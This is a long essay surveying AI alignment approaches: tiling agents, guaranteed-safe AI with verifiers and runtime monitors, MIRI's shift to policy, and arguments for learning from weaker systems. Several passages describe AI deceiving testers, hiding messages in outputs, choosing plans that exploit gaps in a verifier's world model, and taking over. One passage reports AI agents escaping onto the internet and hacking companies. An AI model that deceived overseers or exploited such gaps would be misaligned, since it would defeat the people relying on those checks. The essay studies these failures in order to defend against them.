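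Work on tiling has continued most directly from the earlier papers. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the all-knowing agent in the 2025 theorem with one that learns, using a logical inductor for its beliefs. Such an agent may misjudge the value of its options or which one it will later choose. The proof gives a bound in which these errors add up along the chain of reasoning rather than multiply, and under certain conditions their average over time shrinks to zero. Every quantity in the bound is one of the agent's own estimates, so the agent can see its reasons for not modifying itself.

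An average can shrink to zero while mistakes continue. An agent that went badly wrong on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on would satisfy the theorem, and one of those days might be the critical try. The proof also needs assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other, unless the agent must explore, that is, keep trying actions to learn their value. Exploration is harmless in a simulation but undesirable in an AI that could disempower everyone.

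Demski is now at AFFINE. His MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, describes a project with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. This is closer to the problem people face than an agent's trust in itself, since people have to decide whether to rely on a system whose reasoning they can't follow. In a later MATS profile, Demski writes that if the research goes well, it would yield advice for engineers working on systems such as large language models. He has already begun guessing what that advice might be, so that people can try it on existing AI systems.

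## Guaranteed-safe AI and what its proofs are about

People who can't follow an AI's reasoning may still be able to check its results. A computer might need years to find the prime factors of a very large number, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors together. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on the same asymmetry, because checking a proof that a plan is safe is far easier than understanding the AI that proposed it.

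### Proofs from an untrusted author

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out an early version of the idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed. Checking a proof is easier, because a computer only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Metamath, a library of machine-checked mathematics, has a checker with just 300 lines of code. Even an AI far cleverer than its users cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker, whatever its motives. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write programs and the proofs about them, but not the checker.

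Their basic component is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. This software comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and a computer can check the proof before running the code. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code, and they would apply the same rule to machines that act on the physical world. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposed rules, the design software would output only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

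Tegmark and Omohundro expected most of these programs to be ordinary code, because neural networks looked too messy inside to verify. They expected networks to discover useful methods and AI tools to then rewrite those methods as code.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases its argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find that way. But the theorem shows only that, if there is no proof, some situation consistent with the axioms violates the property. If the axioms describe the world loosely, that situation may never occur in reality. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument is strongest for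 something like a computer chip, which engineers can describe almost completely.

### The three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) widened the idea into a family of approaches. Each combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

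A verifier can check some rules without a world model. For example, it can check that a program never prints a certain word by looking at the program alone. But to check a rule about consequences, such as that nobody should get hurt, it also needs a world model that describes how the program's outputs lead to those consequences. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect whether the rule is satisfied.

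A system must be able to satisfy the safety specification completely, unlike the scores that developers usually train an AI to maximise. Once a plan meets the specification, the AI gains nothing by optimising further, which removes some of the pressure behind Goodhart's law. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules, plus a shorter list of rules for situations the designers did not anticipate.

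The verifier connects the two. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a policy π chooses the AI's actions from everything it has observed so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier calculates or estimates. If that number is the highest probability of harm that the world model allows, the guarantee has this form:

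P(harm under π) ≤ ε, for every probability distribution that m allows.

The AI's weights and motives don't appear in this inequality, but the probability is a probability in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one does not correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
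|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Ordinary language, with a black-box AI to interpret it | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few tractable properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
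| 4 | Simplified models with a proof that they are sound relative to physical laws | Logical formula with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
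| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with a search of internal states |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 with a known bound on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including formal proof |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Designers can use different levels for different parts of one system, such as exact physics for its sensors and a rougher model for the people around it. But a high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator gives very reliable information about the simulator but doesn't show that the system is safe in the real world.

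Engineers already write good world models by hand for aircraft controllers and similar devices. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program that people can read, or that AI could learn a range of possible theories from data and weigh them by the evidence. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model as they go, along with a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models as a research goal but notes that they remain hard to build. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world, or what "safe" means, fully enough.

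### What testing can't bound

Developers mostly test AI by searching for bad behaviour and correcting what they find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, developers still can't quantify the remaining risk. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day. Someone could even give a model a hidden trigger that testers would have to break a cipher to find.

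Testing can sometimes put a numerical bound on a system's failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This conclusion is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles, the company would need about three million miles without a failure. The result would also apply only while driving conditions stayed the same. Other drivers might, for example, become more aggressive once they learned that the cars always give way.

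For an AI that could take over, the same calculation would require about three million trials in which it had a real opportunity to do so, and people might not survive the first. A proof needs no trials because it covers every case in the model, including those too dangerous to create. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. However, the engineers who developed that theory could learn from many collapsed bridges.

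### Leaving room for ignorance

A world model can be a sound overapproximation, which includes every outcome that can happen and possibly some that can't, so it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. For example, nobody can predict when the driver of the car in front will brake, but a model can allow for braking at any moment, with any force up to the most that tyres can deliver. If a following car is safe in all of these cases, it is safe in the real one too.

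The extra outcomes are a drawback because they may include accidents that can't really happen. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro gives the example of a program that calculates x − x, where x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple bounding method treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1, which is correct but nearly useless. If the unsafe region starts at 0.5, this method can't show that the program is safe. Better methods keep track of how quantities depend on each other, but they take more work.

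If records show that a pump fails in 1% of weeks, the world model can include that probability. When nobody has reliable odds, the uncertainty is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Suppose an operator may leave a valve open or closed, and the chance of an accident is 2% with it open and 0.1% with it closed. A modeller who treats the two positions as equally likely gets 1.05%, which is far too low if this operator always leaves the valve open. A cautious model allows both positions without assigning either a probability. The verifier must then use the worse case, so it can guarantee only that the chance of an accident is at most 2%. This is why the world model in the formal definition returns a set of distributions instead of a single one. Dalrymple and colleagues would represent human behaviour the same way, since an accurate model of a person would itself be a form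 of general AI.

The difference matters when an opponent is involved. Omohundro notes that ordinary probabilities are fine for events an opponent can't influence. Mechanical engineers have good figures for the strength of steel beams, but those figures are of little use if someone has tampered with the beams at the factory.

### A tank with a valid proof

A small example contains all three parts. A controller reads the temperature T of the liquid in a tank once a minute. The world model is

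T' = T + u + w, with |w| ≤ 2.

Here T' is the temperature a minute later, u is the change the heater or cooler causes, and w is a disturbance from everything else, such as the weather. The model assigns no probabilities to the values of w. The safety specification is T ≤ 100 at every reading. The controller sets u = +5 if T ≤ 90 and u = −5 otherwise.

Suppose the tank starts at or below 100 degrees. The proof has two cases:

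1. If T ≤ 90, the controller heats, and T' is at most 90 + 5 + 2 = 97.
2. If T is above 90 but no higher than 100, the controller cools, and T' is at most 100 − 5 + 2 = 97.

So whenever the temperature is at most 100, it is at most 97 a minute later. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so the temperature never exceeds 100. Two additions cover every sequence of disturbances that the model allows, which no number of tests could do.

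Suppose someone connects a hot pipe and the disturbance reaches 12. From T = 90, the next temperature is 90 + 5 + 12 = 107, which violates the safety requirement. The proof is still correct, because it showed only that the temperature stays at or below 100 if the disturbance never exceeds 2.

The designers could have assumed |w| ≤ 12 from the beginning. The controller could then heat only at 83 degrees or below, since 83 + 5 + 12 = 100, and it would need a cooler that removes at least 12 degrees a minute instead of 5. The tank would be safer, although a disturbance of 13 could still push it above 100 degrees. It would also be more expensive and would often run cooler than it needs to.

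Platzer (2019) makes the same point with a joke in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Renaming the file for a verified model of a bouncing ball to "car" does not make any car safer. The model isn't even right for balls, because it assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can also check the world model while the system runs, using a runtime monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows. In the tank, the monitor can calculate the disturbance after each reading as w = T' − T − u and raise an alarm if it is above 2 or below −2. Whether the alarm comes in time depends on the size of the first disturbance outside that range and the temperature when it happens.

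| Temperature before | Heating | Disturbance | Temperature after | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | +5 | 4 | 99 | In time |
| 80 | +5 | 12 | 97 | In time |
| 90 | +5 | 12 | 107 | Too late |

In the last row the monitor works perfectly, but the accident itself is the first evidence that the model is wrong. As long as the model has held so far, the controller's own action never takes the tank above 95 degrees, so the alarm always comes in time if the first disturbance outside the model is no larger than 5 degrees. If designers could show that disturbances never grow by more than 3 degrees from one minute to the next, they would know that the monitor is fast enough, but that is another assumption about the world.

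An alarm is useful only if something can be done about it. In the second row the tank is at 97 degrees, and if the disturbance stays at 12, the ordinary controller will cool by 5 and let the temperature rise to 104. A backup has to remove at least 9 degrees a minute to keep the tank from going above 100. One that removes 15 would bring the tank down to 94, and could keep it at or below 100 for any disturbance up to 15. The backup therefore needs its own proof, which must allow for larger disturbances than the main controller's proof does.

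Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain why some errors are easier to catch than others. If a faulty controller orders heating at 95 degrees, a monitor can replace the order before it reaches the heater. But an error in the world model becomes visible only through its physical effects, and "there is no way of reverting time". A monitor for a car should therefore check whether the car still has room to stop, not just whether it is still a foot from the one in front. Mitsch and Platzer derive conditions of this kind from the safety proof, so a satisfied monitor guarantees safe behaviour for as long as the model continues to hold.

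Engineers have long used this arrangement, which they call a Simplex architecture. An advanced, unverified controller runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when trouble is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. For the robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), the backup can be as simple as stopping.

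A newer version doesn't require even the backup controller to be verified beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, add a decision module that always holds a plan known to be safe indefinitely, such as steering to the roadside and stopping. It works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
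2. A second controller, also unverified, adds a plan for reaching safety after that command.
3. The decision module checks whether the whole sequence stays safe under every disturbance in the model.
4. If it does, the sequence replaces the stored plan. If it doesn't, or if the check takes too long, the module carries on with the old plan.

The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it stays safe however badly the two controllers behave. In a simulation with 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision. With the decision module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. Mehmood and colleagues state that the method assumes an accurate model of the system. An aircraft in a stronger wind than the model allows would therefore have the same problem as the tank with the hot pipe.

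This design resembles what proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have in mind for a powerful AI, but it needs a safe state to retreat to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, and for an AI that manages an economy it's hard to say what the equivalent of pulling over would be. The designers must also be able to observe the things that matter. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes similar safeguards for machines that contain large AI models, warns that a monitor can't observe every property that a verifier can prove.

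### Shorter promises

Designers can also make a guarantee more reliable by limiting how long it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If the model of a tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any minute, the probability of safety is at least 0.994 for an hour, 0.87 for a day and 0.36 for a week. The true figures may be higher, since an error in the model doesn't always lead to an accident.

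Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited period and then moving it to a safe state unless the verifier approves another period. Short periods are easier to verify, and the designers can correct the model between them. But renewing the guarantee does not by itself reduce the total risk. If the probability of safety is 0.994 for each hour, it is again about 0.36 for a week of 168 hours. The risk falls only if the designers learn something during the pauses or the AI spends less time in control.

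A verifier also needs a source for ε other than the world model, because ε is the chance that the world model is wrong.

### One try at the world model

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, calls guaranteed-safe AI safety engineering for a certain range of capable systems. The range starts with AIs that may be unsafe for people to deal with directly, because they could manipulate their users or copy themselves to other computers. She does not claim that it includes AIs that could discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone. This limit makes sense, since an AI that used physics missing from the world model could do things the verifier's checks did not cover. Ammann also says that the approach does not solve ambitious alignment, the project of giving a highly advanced AI the right goals. She thinks it suits electricity grids and supply chains, which people understand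 well scientifically, but not chatbots.

A critical try could still happen within that band. With the guarantee, people no longer have to predict how an AI will behave when it has a real chance to take over, but they need a world model that is sound in that situation, and a specification, checker and hardware with no fatal flaw. This is a great improvement for some machines, such as DNA synthesisers. Their chemistry doesn't change when someone tests them, so people can study them safely and expect the results to carry over.

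The improvement is smaller if the AI itself looks for errors in the model. Suppose one in a million of the plans that pass the check would be disastrous because of something the modellers left out. If the plans came at random, each would carry a one-in-a-million risk, but a hostile AI that understood the omission could propose a disastrous plan first. The (1 − ε)^n formula gives no assurance of safety here unless ε already allows for an AI that chooses plans for which the model is wrong.

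Ammann suggests a precaution against AIs that hide messages or other tricks in their answers. The designers can demand a proof that the AI's solution is the only one that meets their requirements. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which leaves it at most one bit of influence. This severely restricts a hostile AI, but many useful tasks have more than one good solution. The proof also doesn't help if the only solution is harmful in a way that the world model leaves out.

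Yudkowsky's point about survivable experiments also applies to the whole guaranteed-safe arrangement. Engineers can test it against existing AIs, but they can't safely test it against an AI that could defeat it and then take over. Yudkowsky compares clever plans for avoiding ruin to aircraft wings, which don't repeal the law of gravity. But wings do keep aircraft in the air. A limited guarantee could likewise raise the chance of getting through the critical try, although engineers would still need to succeed the first time.

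The guarantee is also limited to AIs whose outputs pass through a verifier, and another developer could run a similar AI without one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose addressing this with a worldwide standard for powerful hardware, which would take political as well as technical work.

More modest uses of the same methods may help sooner. *Provably Safe AI* argues that provably secure infrastructure would make a takeover harder. If computer networks and biological laboratories could withstand stronger attacks, an AI would need greater abilities before it could threaten everyone. That would delay the critical try and give people more time to learn from failures they can survive.

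## MIRI's turn from research to policy

MIRI's leaders still accept the single-try premise, but they no longer expect theory such as agent foundations to be ready in time. Since they also believe that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, they want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI until alignment is solved, even if that takes a very long time.

### From mathematics to engineering

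Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, and he assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He dropped this assumption after studying the problem, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. It then spent several years building a community of people worried about such risks, partly through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it cut back on public outreach in 2013 to concentrate on mathematical research, the reverse of its recent turn to policy.

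Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus until 2017, when most of the effort moved to projects that needed more engineering. MIRI's *2018 Update*, written mainly by Soares, explains the change. He, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein wanted to work on the same confusions through software and experiments. They hoped to find new basic methods for building AI that would let developers understand how a system thinks. MIRI recruited software engineers for this work. It also kept the results secret by default, because it feared that publishing them would help others build dangerous AI sooner.

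Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Part of the trouble was slow progress, because alignment researchers work under a deadline and, he wrote, may do better to drop a slow project and look for one that could still affect the first powerful systems. Several of MIRI's staff, including Soares, kept some hope in the underlying theory, and a few stayed on to try to rescue the work.

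This applied to the projects begun in 2017, though readers have sometimes mistaken it for a judgement on agent foundations. MIRI continued to support that older programme, and the same document describes theoretical work by Garrabrant and Kosoy as MIRI's most interesting public research of the year.

### The 2024 strategy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and didn't find one. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

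Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023, and the announcement of his appointment states that technical research was no longer MIRI's top priority. He wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024, that the priorities changed because he thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away, although one person expected it to take 52.

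Politics had also become more promising. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

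MIRI therefore ranked policy and communications above research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. Bourgon admitted that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but he chose them because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

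Someone at MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update. The dissenter accepted a short push on policy but thought research was what MIRI did best over the longer term. In the dissenter's view, governments and AI companies would need technical arguments for why the risk exists, preferably backed by experiments, and safety standards that regulators could measure. The dissenter thought MIRI was better placed to supply these than to win over the public.

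If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off-switch", meaning the laws, controls on computing power and procedures they would need to impose a halt quickly. Later in 2024, MIRI published its communications strategy, which aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) worldwide. Its staff would avoid the usual political bargaining because they expected compromise to produce laws too weak to matter. They also wrote that it would be tragic if people never built smarter-than-human systems. A halt would therefore only postpone the critical try, and somebody would still have to solve alignment before the halt ended.

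A commenter objected that MIRI wanted to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments and analogies. The commenter put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI put it above 80%. The commenter also complained that MIRI's theory made no new predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another reader replied that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, as they can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. A third pointed out that climate forecasters also make predictions for 2040 and 2070. MIRI's case would be stronger with more such intermediate predictions.

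### Smarter people first

According to another footnote to the 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at "its current level of cognitive ability". They would first make people more intelligent, for example by uploading (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer), and then have these smarter people work out how to align AI. In further support of this order, Bourgon argued that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume work on AI after a halt, whereas he expected enhancing people to be far less risky and its success much easier to recognise. He added that MIRI's staff differed in how much hope they had for the idea.

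Readers raised two main problems with the uploading plan. One wrote that uploading was many decades away while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away, so the plan depends on a very long halt to AI development. Another worried that even a kind person, made superintelligent and run for what would feel like millions of years, might accidentally destroy everyone else. Enhancing an upload would therefore also be a critical try. A third reader suggested uploading many people and enhancing them slowly, so that nobody got far ahead of the rest. Starting from a human mind is probably safer than starting from a trained network, but it would still require good reasons to think the person's values would survive enhancement.

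### The end of the agent foundations team

At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI to continue as independent researchers. MIRI (2024) explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results from such work in the time available. MIRI's managers, who called some of the team's work "stellar", had considered giving it a different focus or letting it run as an independent group with MIRI handling its money before they decided to part ways.

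Demski put it more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted that August, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Discussions before the decision and the search for grants and jobs afterward had taken up much of his research time that year. Several people inside and outside MIRI told him to carry on with roughly the same work, and he planned to do so.

He also criticised the secrecy he had worked under. The idea had always been that if MIRI found something good enough, something would happen, but it was never clear to him what. He thought secret research went significantly more slowly because it got less feedback, although some of his colleagues disagreed.

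### The campaign for a halt

By the end of 2024 MIRI was stating its position without much qualification. Alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research, a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was extremely likely. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, gave MIRI's argument in five steps:

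1. AI progress will not stop at human ability.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this.

The state of theory matters most in the third step. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", so in principle a much better understanding could prevent that outcome.

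Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. A sample treaty went online with the book. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could carry out and police a halt, then expanded the treaty into a draft international agreement. The team had already commented on American standards for managing AI risk and joined working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. It also compared four possible government responses to AI that is about to surpass people, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

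MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Around seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, worked full-time on communications, and MIRI continued a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.

In 2026 MIRI moved closer to being a campaigning news organisation. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces a daily AI news and commentary service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy, in the hope of reaching readers who don't yet worry about extinction. It also reports an article in *The Hill* urging the American government to lead a global halt, and six papers by the governance team for a workshop at a machine learning conference. It lists no new technical alignment research.

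Events that year brought MIRI's demands closer to mainstream politics. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies. By September, legislators in the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In the autumn, according to MIRI, heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees called for a possible slowdown. Soares was not much more hopeful after these events, and in October he said that humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

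A law also has to define what it bans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticises an American bill that would outlaw certain traits as precursors of superintelligence, because by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has them. Some overlap is hard to avoid because nobody can say exactly where the critical try lies. A ban that is sure to take effect before that point will probably cover some systems that would have done no harm.

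### How much the turn proves about theory

80,000 Hours' introduction to the book *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe their research would be "too little, too late". They had strong reasons to want the research to succeed and had worked on it for longer than almost anyone, so their loss of hope deserves weight. But the evidence for "too little" differs from the evidence for "too late".

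Forecasters can conclude that a theory will come too late just because they expect dangerous AI sooner, even if work on the theory is going as well as before. A theory that needs 25 more years of work will be ready in time if dangerous AI is 40 years away, but 16 years late if dangerous AI is nine years away. Bourgon's update and the announcement about the agent foundations team both give the speed of AI development as one reason for pessimism. MIRI therefore changed its mind partly because it thought less time was left. It did so before AI systems began to prove hard theorems, which could change how fast the theory progresses.

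The evidence for "too little" is harder to judge. MIRI kept most of the 2017 work secret, so outsiders can't examine what went wrong, and Soares was unsure. If Demski is right that secrecy slowed the research, some of the failure came from the way MIRI worked and is weak evidence about the problem itself. MIRI was also one small organisation, whose spending peaked in 2020 at under $8 million, and it had its own ideas about what a theory should look like.

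Replies to the 2024 update pressed this last point. They argued that conceptual progress often comes suddenly, so discouraging results so far are weak evidence about the years ahead, and that MIRI may have been so attached to its own framework that it mistook that framework's limits for the limits of every approach. These are fair reasons to continue alignment research, but poor reasons to let AI development continue in the meantime, because nobody can ensure that a breakthrough will come before the critical try.

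MIRI turned to policy without concluding that theory was useless. Bourgon wrote that research was unlikely to succeed soon enough if policy did not give it more time, which a halt is meant to do. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the aim as stopping "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward".

One reader of the update predicted that MIRI would win little political influence but succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". If so, the world would lose some of its theorists without getting a halt to AI development. Supporters of the turn answered that if researchers can't speed up alignment, somebody has to slow down AI, or their work won't be finished when people need it. Even Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good to have the option of a pause so that alignment research could keep up.

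The reply is sound but incomplete, because a halt only helps theory if people are working on theory when it begins. Another reader argued, in the case of uploading, that if a pause may be short or fragile, a field should train its researchers beforehand so that they can use all of it. The same holds for agent foundations, and MIRI left that preparation to others when it let its team go. The footnote about smarter people weakens the reply further, because Soares and Yudkowsky would spend much of the extra time enhancing human intelligence before anyone returned to alignment.

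The short timelines that led MIRI to give up on research may also leave too little time for its policy work. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nothing slows development. He argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause, or at least a sharp slowdown, within six to twelve months. He thinks most people doing non-technical work on AI safety are following plans that can't produce results that soon. He wants them to press the companies or the government of California, and to turn to Washington if there is a much worse incident than those of 2026. An international treaty is likely to take longer than any of these. Jurkovic also wants some people to keep working on alignment in case superintelligence arrives without a pause.

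## The case for learning from weaker systems

Many researchers who work on today's AI systems expect to see alignment fail in systems too weak to do lasting harm, work out why, and fix each fault before anyone builds something stronger. They aren't counting on a finished theory or a halt in AI development. They can accept the single-try premise and still think this approach will work if enough of what they learn carries over to stronger systems.

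### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered Yudkowsky's list of lethalities in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. His first complaint was that Yudkowsky often blurs this with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejected. He pointed out that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures to study, and standards they could not yet meet for understanding the inside of a network.

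Christiano also wrote that it is incredibly hard to solve a scientific problem without experiments and failures to learn from. This is a problem for anyone relying on prior theory, because if nothing carries over from weaker systems, theorists have nothing to check their theories against either. Christiano had a low opinion of Yudkowsky's record at predicting how science would go. Yudkowsky had predicted that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, which they later found, and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

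Some problems might stay hidden until systems are dangerous. The usual example is an AI that behaves well only to deceive its developers. Christiano thought researchers could study this kind of deception in advance. He granted that developers who failed to solve it would not notice other problems, but he didn't think this changed the overall odds much, since they would fail anyway without solving deception and could study the other problems once they had. He also doubted that AIs would hide their abilities for long while waiting for a chance to strike. Training rewards impressive results, which discourages AIs from holding back, so he expected developers to see weaker versions of a dangerous ability first.

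Carlsmith makes a similar case in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Developers can still learn from any failure that people survive. For instance, they might catch AIs in a failed takeover attempt. The Moon landing, his example of success at the first attempt, came after long rehearsal. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. Carlsmith adds that some critical tries may be safer than they look. If training doesn't tend to produce AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power, developers could succeed without having learned how to prevent such faking.

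Yudkowsky is right that surviving small failures doesn't mean you can survive the large one, and neither Christiano nor Carlsmith denies this. In Yudkowsky's examples, France could survive losing skirmishes but not the war, and people who start a shoe company can redesign the shoe many times but get one shot at the company. But founders who have already made fifty bad shoes and learned from them have a better chance with the company than founders who have made none. Practice on weaker AI systems can likewise make the final failure less likely, even though it doesn't make that failure survivable.

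Another of Yudkowsky's replies is a stronger objection to the comparison with Apollo. The Moon was the same whether or not NASA was rehearsing, but an AI may behave differently when it is being tested. He compares testing an AI safely to choosing a city's future dictator by how the candidate behaves as a boy, when he knows that bigger people are watching and will punish him for misbehaving.

### First try or last try

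Some critics object to the word "first". They argue that AI systems are already fairly general but far too weak to overpower humanity, and that they improve in increments, even if quickly. By the time a system could take over, developers will have aligned, or failed to align, many earlier ones. On this view, the dangerous system is the last of many tries, and each earlier try gave developers evidence about the next. Earlier AIs will probably also have helped build it.

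Christiano gives the technical basis for this view in his list. Yudkowsky expects alignment to fail when it has to generalize from low intelligence to high. Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, because developers keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He also expects early powerful AIs to carry out big projects by combining skills they practised on smaller tasks where feedback was quick.

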